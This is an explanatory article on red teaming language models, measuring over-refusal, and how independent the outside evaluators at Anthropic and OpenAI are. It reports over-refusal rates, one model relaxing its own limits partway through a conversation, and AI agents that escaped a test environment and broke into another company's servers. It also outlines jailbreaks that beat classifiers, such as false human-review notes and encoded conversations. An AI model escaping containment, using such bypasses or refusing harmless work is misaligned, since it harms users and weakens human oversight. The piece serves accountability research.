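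The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair showed a similar shift.

These prompts came from ordinary use, so the results are weak evidence about determined attackers, who can collect harmless-looking pieces from several conversations. OpenAI has kept the approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of "Safe Completions" tests, with separate tests for agents and for users under 18.

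### Over-refusal in 2026

Recent models rarely refuse harmless requests on their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares four models on harmful and harmless prompts from the same 16 policy areas, in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model alone and with the system prompt it uses on its consumer site:

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, alone | With system prompt | Harmless requests refused, alone | With system prompt |
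|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The pattern resembles Phi-3's, but with much lower rates. For every model, the system prompt made harmful answers rarer and refusals of harmless requests more common. The tradeoff was better for some models than for others. With the system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers less often than Sonnet 5 and also refused fewer harmless requests.

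Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests worst of the four. Most of its gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical details meant to reduce the danger. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and notes that many discouraged drug use. Graders may disagree about partial answers like these, because the same details can be read as harm reduction or as instructions.

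*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that current models get close to perfect scores on the older over-refusal tests. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a more difficult set of prompts that look unsafe, Opus 5 refused 6.2%, about 70 times its rate on Anthropic's test. A separate filter blocked another 17.4% before the model could answer.

Anthropic's table leaves out such filters, but its customers can't avoid them. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its filters passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one general index of AI ability, and another tester reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the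 biology blocks by about 85% in August.

Comparisons between companies are harder. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology research prompts, notes that developers compete on claims of fewer false refusals, but that no shared evidence supports these claims for scientific work.

### How a repair disappears

Later training can undo a repair because it changes the same weights. Suppose the developer of the restaurant chatbot fixes the fake-review problem and then trains the chatbot to write better advertising. The new examples all reward doing what the customer asks, and none involves fake reviews, so nothing in them preserves the chatbot's refusal to write them. Mixing in old safety examples can help, but the developer still has to check the result. Olmo 3 became less safe after SFT even though its later training included attack data.

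A recent case at OpenAI shows why old tests are worth repeating on each new model. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a set of requests for help evading the screening meant to stop biological misuse. With the separate filters switched off, earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused these requests, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. SecureBio reported this within four days of getting access. A week later, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

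The filters had blocked these requests throughout, so users of the finished product were probably never exposed. But testing only the complete product would not have revealed that the other layer of protection, the model's own refusals, had almost disappeared. The perfect score after the repair is encouraging, but tests with new harmful and harmless requests would be needed to show whether OpenAI had restored the model's earlier judgment or made it refuse anything on the subject.

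Customers can also accidentally weaken a repair when they fine-tune a model for their own work. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that a little further training could undo the safety training of all 15 open language models it tested. The models can remain just as useful afterwards, so a customer who measures only performance may not notice. Microsoft advises teams to run safety tests alongside their usual ones whenever they adapt a model. The original developer can't do this for them because it never sees most of the adapted versions.

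In other cases the repair still works where it was trained but doesn't extend to new situations. When Bianchi and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful questions, it still complied fairly often with the same kind of request phrased as an instruction. Safety training in English may also carry over less well to languages with less training data, as *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* warns. New tools cause the same problem, as Gemini 2.5's results with the calendar showed.

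A model may not apply a repair consistently even within one conversation. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model behind Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation. A test that ends at the first refusal would count those conversations as successes.

### Why old findings become regression tests

Software developers keep a regression test for every bug they fix and run it on each new version, in case a later change brings the bug back. Red-team findings can serve the same purpose, and rerunning them takes little effort because someone has already done the creative work of finding the attack.

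For the restaurant chatbot, the developer would keep as tests the twelve original conversations that produced fake testimonials, some reworded versions, and matching harmless requests. The harmless requests show whether a later repair has made the chatbot refuse requests for honest reviews. Each prompt needs several runs, because the chatbot may fail only occasionally.

A failed regression test is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, but a pass becomes less informative over time. Even if the developer has kept the prompts out of training, they eventually test for tricks that are a few years old. Once every new model passes, developers can no longer use the test to tell which is better, as has happened with the older over-refusal tests.

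The correct response to a test prompt can also change. OpenAI's older policy called for refusing any request that resembled a search for advice on wrongdoing. Under safe completion, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, as long as the answer wouldn't materially help someone steal a car. A test that still expected a refusal would record the new behaviour as a failure, and a developer who changed the model to pass it would bring back the over-refusal that the new policy was meant to remove.

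Developers therefore have to revise their tests, which makes it harder to track progress over time. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its old test of influence operations, such as networks of fake social media accounts. The new test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and includes harmful work that looks routine, such as debugging code or sorting posts. It also counts partial help as a failure. A model could score worse on the new test than its predecessor did on the old one without being any less safe, so Anthropic ran the earlier models on the new test too.

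## How independent are red teams, and what do they report?

The people who revise a developer's tests usually work for the developer. An independent red team can check their choices, but "independent" can mean very different things. At Microsoft, it meant a separate team inside the company. Elsewhere it can mean a government agency, a nonprofit or a contractor.

Six questions make a claim of independence easier to check:

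1. Who pays the testers? People who hope for another contract have a reason to go easy on the client.
2. Who sets the scope? A red team can't report failures in areas it wasn't allowed to test.
3. What access do the testers get, and for how long?
4. Who decides what they publish?
5. Does anyone have to respond to what they find?
6. Who can delay or stop a release?

A team can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. An in-house red team usually has the best access, since its members can ask the training team what changed and test a new version the same day. But the developer pays them, sets their priorities and controls what the public learns. An outsider with a free account can choose what to look for, but sees only the finished product, and the company doesn't have to respond to their messages.

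Independence also has a technical benefit, since outsiders can supply the fresh attacks that a good test of a repair needs.

### Experts the developer invites

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, the company's staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they know the model and have seen the early results. For GPT-4, they prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, they were more interested in misinformation and bias. The outside experts can then widen the scope, and some receive open-ended instructions.

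The version of the model that the experts receive affects whether their findings can still reach post-training. The paper compares four options:

| What the red team gets | What the findings can still influence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An early version without safety measures | The first rounds of post-training | The model is harder to use and behaves differently from the one users will get |
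| A version with some safety measures | Later post-training and the first filters | Its safety doesn't match the final product's |
| A fully protected version before release | Remaining gaps in the safeguards | It may lack monitoring and penalties for misuse |
| The released product | Later updates | People are already using it |

An early test gives the developer time to build training data, but some of its findings will be out of date by release. A test in the last week before release shows more accurately what users will face, but by then adjusting a filter is probably easier than retraining the model.

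After a campaign, OpenAI's staff decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they can write one or change the behavior they want from the model. The paper acknowledges that outside red teamers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. The company settles these disagreements, so an expert's finding may never become a training example even if both sides agree on what the model did.

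The paper notes that early access can give the experts an advantage in research or business, which is also a reason for them to stay on good terms with the company. It concludes that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold people accountable for the risks it uncovers. OpenAI's program, as the paper describes it, provides neither, though it does give the company better information for its own decisions.

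OpenAI also invites whole organisations to test its models. For GPT-5, it had them test hacking, deception, long-running autonomous work and the planning of laboratory experiments, and let them use their own methods. Most of these tests measured what the model could do, and a worrying result wouldn't necessarily call for new refusal training.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. It said it reports their findings in its system cards, the documents that accompany a release, "where possible and relevant". The company decides what counts as relevant, so a system card may omit important findings.

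### Bounties and uninvited testers

Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI raised the top reward in its bug bounty program to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical security flaws. Many security flaws are weaknesses in ordinary software and have nothing to do with a model's training.

A bounty brings in people the developer would never have thought to hire. They are still valuable now that automated attackers are so strong. Anvil, an automated attacker, beat the human participants in Anthropic's bounties, but the humans used strategies that Anvil didn't. Yet the developer still writes the rules, and participants have little reason to spend a month on a problem that earns no reward. Bounty results are also a poor measure of how common failures are, because people who find nothing usually don't file a report.

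Someone who finds a flaw outside such a program has a harder time. Suppose a researcher discovers a way to make several companies' chatbots write fake medical testimonials. The researcher has to find the right contact at each company and persuade the staff that the failure is real. Testing the attack may also have broken the companies' terms of use, so they could close the researcher's accounts or even sue.

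Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI flaw reporting lags far behind its equivalent in software security. They propose a standard flaw report, which would make failures easier to reproduce and sort, and disclosure programs that accept a wide range of flaws. They also want a legal "safe harbor", a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Finally, they propose a system for passing reports to everyone affected, which would help with attacks that work on several models, as many did in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

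A developer could object that attackers would claim to be researchers to get safe harbor protection. Clear rules reduce this problem, because a tester who reports a jailbreak promptly and hasn't touched other people's data is easy to distinguish from someone who sells the jailbreak. The current legal risk is also likely to deter careful researchers more than criminals.

### Government testers and Anthropic's classifiers

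Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the best-documented case of government red teaming. Before and after Anthropic released models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI tested several successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for jailbreaks.

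Anthropic's test was close to the hardest a developer can set. It gave the testers models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so they could work out an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defenses. It also gave them details of how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, the criteria for prohibited content, and the classifiers' scores, which showed whether an attack was getting closer to success. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in touch every day.

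The testers found several types of weakness, and Anthropic describes its response to each:

- Some false notes, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed the conversation, got past an early classifier. Anthropic patched this.
- One universal jailbreak encoded a harmful conversation so that the usual detection missed it. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking the one example.
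- Other attacks disguised or split up harmful text. Anthropic used these to improve its detection.
- The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using this finding to improve the safeguards.

The second response is especially encouraging, because it addressed more than the known attack. But Anthropic doesn't give failure rates from before and after these changes, or report whether the testers retried each type of attack on the repaired version. It also doesn't mention any changes to the training of Claude itself, so although these findings led to better safeguards around the model, they aren't evidence that red teaming improved its post-training.

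The institutes are publicly funded, so they don't depend on a developer's fees. They also have expertise in areas such as weapons and intelligence that companies would struggle to hire. But the collaboration was voluntary. Anthropic chose what to provide, and it acted on the findings by choice. A developer that was less interested in safety, or that had a rival about to launch a better product, might not act on them.

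### METR inside Anthropic

In 2026 some evaluators moved into the companies' offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Some serious failures could happen while a company is still using a model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, markets itself as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its argument about timing is still sound, and it also applies to ordinary repairs, since training data is easier to change before the final weeks of development.

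Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, "employee-like access". The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it financially. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

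Three weeks later, a right to redact limited what METR could report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was able to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

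Readers know this because METR had kept the right to tell them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check METR's reasoning themselves, but they know roughly which parts they are taking on trust.

The amount of redaction probably depends on the subject. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A jailbreak's failure rate is usually less sensitive than the speed of a company's research, which is close to a trade secret, so a red team might be able to publish much more of its evidence under the same terms.

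In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

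The ties are a weakness, but METR's disclosure about the redactions suggests that they haven't stopped it from publishing unwelcome information. There is also some evidence of influence. When METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, it published an original review and an updated one, and expected the company to change the public report in line with the updated one. METR also drew on material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public version.

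The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners who work inside banks. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, unlike bank examiners, whom the bank can't dismiss. If the two seriously disagree about a release, METR can publish its view, but it may lose its place inside the company.

### OpenAI's dismissals and its terms for evaluators

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Within weeks, contact with an evaluator was the central issue in a dispute over three dismissals.

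In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They then published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI responded the next day.

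OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he did it. According to the letter, Balesni carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to raise concerns.

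OpenAI hasn't given more detail publicly about what the three did, so an outsider can't tell whose account is right. An employee could break a reasonable rule while helping an evaluator, or a company could use such a rule to punish someone for being too candid. Either way, an employee who sees the case without knowing the details may decide it is safer not to talk to evaluators at all.

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations:

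| Evaluator | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce (six weeks) | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception | It can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
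| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* answers most of the six questions directly. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce may publicly disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. The full version of the report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms neither require the committee to act on the report nor allow Transluce to delay a release.

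Apollo's terms are similar. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) don't let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. If the company won't confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

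Goodfire, by contrast, helps OpenAI monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. This may well make the models safer, but that doesn't make it an outside check in the way that METR's or Apollo's reports might be.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

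One advantage of a list of approved employees is that the people on it know they may talk. But an evaluator most needs to hear from people with concerns that management hasn't anticipated, and they are less likely to be on the list. After the October dismissals, few employees would want an evaluator to call their employer in response to their first message.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI and was first author of its paper on external red teaming, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

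The critics are right that the program falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had a similar complaint, and didn't think an embedded assessment with such a limited scope could be credible. According to Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Still, the evaluators will see unreleased models and training records that outside red teams rarely see, so the program could produce useful findings even if it can't settle the larger questions.

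Before the OpenAI agreement, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. None of the reports from OpenAI's program had appeared by early December, so it is too early to know how much influence they will have.

### Can an outsider trace one finding to a repair?

Developers' early claims about red teaming were often hard to interpret, because a statement such as "experts red-teamed the model before release" could describe six months of attacks or an afternoon. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined industry cases and a large body of research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They found that red-teaming exercises often had a vague purpose and differed in what people tested, who did the testing and what happened to the results. They argued that presenting red teaming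 as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", a show of safety with little effect.

System cards have become much longer and now often give failure rates. But a reader who wants to trace a finding to its repair needs to know what failed, what the developer changed, and how the new version did on the same attack and on new ones. It also helps to know whether the repair made the model refuse harmless requests.

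Published cases usually include some of this information. Red teamers found that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used their data to develop safeguards and a test that detects departures from the approved voices. Red teamers also found ways to make DALL-E 3 produce misleading, sexual and self-harm images, and OpenAI used their prompts as the starting point for larger automated tests. Both accounts in the red-teaming paper cover the failure and the resulting test, but not which examples, if any, entered the training data.

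SecureBio's report on missing refusals in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra gives more of the sequence, including a retest of OpenAI's updated variant. This is good evidence that an outside finding led to a quick repair, but readers can't see what data or other changes produced the updated variant.

Among open research projects, Olmo 3 has attack data that anyone can inspect, but most of it came from a general dataset, not from a red team's findings on Olmo itself. AutoRed comes closer to documenting the full process, because Diao and colleagues described the attacks, the number of training examples, and the results on familiar and unfamiliar tests. They had no product or launch date to protect, since they were repairing a small open model for a research paper.

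For the commercial models, outsiders can sometimes trace a finding to a repaired model, but not to a particular change in its training data. The embedded evaluators may be able to trace more. OpenAI lists training data among the resources it can share, and its plan for Apollo includes records of changes made during training. But Apollo is looking for models that subvert their developers, and OpenAI hasn't asked any of the four evaluators to track how ordinary jailbreaks are repaired.

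### Which secrets are worth keeping?

Developers have several reasons for not publishing everything. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* warns that describing a new jailbreak can help people misuse the model. Anthropic says that some safety information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers also want time to fix problems before publication, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include a period for this. Published test prompts may also end up in the next model's training data.

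The first reason is a strong one for withholding the wording of an attack, particularly one that works on many models or helps with weapons. It is a weak one for withholding the failure rate. The fake-review chatbot shows how much a developer could disclose safely. Its public record might read:

- **Finding:** the chatbot writes fake testimonials about real businesses when the user presents the job as another kind of task. There were twelve confirmed cases, and 30% of reworded requests succeeded.
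- **Repair:** the developer added 180 harmful requests with refusals and 180 harmless look-alikes with helpful answers.
- **Retest:** the failure rate was 2% in the settings used for training and 18% in a setting withheld from training.
- **Side effects:** the share of harmless editing jobs that the chatbot refuses, before and after.

A competitor would learn very little from this record, and an attacker would learn only that one approach still works about a fifth of the time. If that seems too much to reveal, the developer could delay publication until it has fixed the remaining weakness, or publish the category without the setting. For biological weapons, it might reasonably publish less and show the rest to a government institute.

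Commercial secrecy is harder for an outsider to assess. A developer may have spent a great deal on its recipe for mixing training data. But it can also label an embarrassing failure rate "confidential", and readers who see only a gap can't tell which was removed. If evaluators can explain what is missing, as METR and Apollo can, excessive redactions are at least harder to hide.

Delaying publication of a red team's findings to allow for repairs makes sense if the delay has an end date. Software security researchers often give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Retraining a model may take longer than fixing a line of code, but without a deadline, a developer could put off publication indefinitely by leaving the repair unfinished.

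### What Europe and the White House ask for

The European Union has the more detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet such duties.

The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test these models, with two main exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

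After release, signatories also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and generally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. This provides part of the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues want, but it covers evaluators whom the developer has accepted, not everyone who finds a flaw.

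The code also bars signatories from training on the inputs and outputs of these evaluators' tests without permission, which keeps the tests useful for the next version. A developer without permission would presumably have to write its own training examples to fix a weakness revealed by the tests.

The code requires signatories to assess whether their safeguards work and whether attackers can get around them, and to report the remaining risk to the EU's AI Office. It doesn't require proof that a developer fixed every weakness found, so a developer could comply with good overall results while leaving a particular weakness open. The AI Act requires developers to document both adversarial testing and changes such as fine-tuning, so the AI Office may be able to connect a finding with a repair even when the public can't. The Act also lets the European Commission restrict a model's access to the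 market, which none of the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI can do.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and much less specific about testing. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI describes its November agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Neither the pledge, as Anthropic describes it, nor these deadlines would require a company to show that it fixed the problems a red team found. The January standards could add this requirement, for example by having the auditor choose a sample of serious findings and rerun the attacks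 on the released model.
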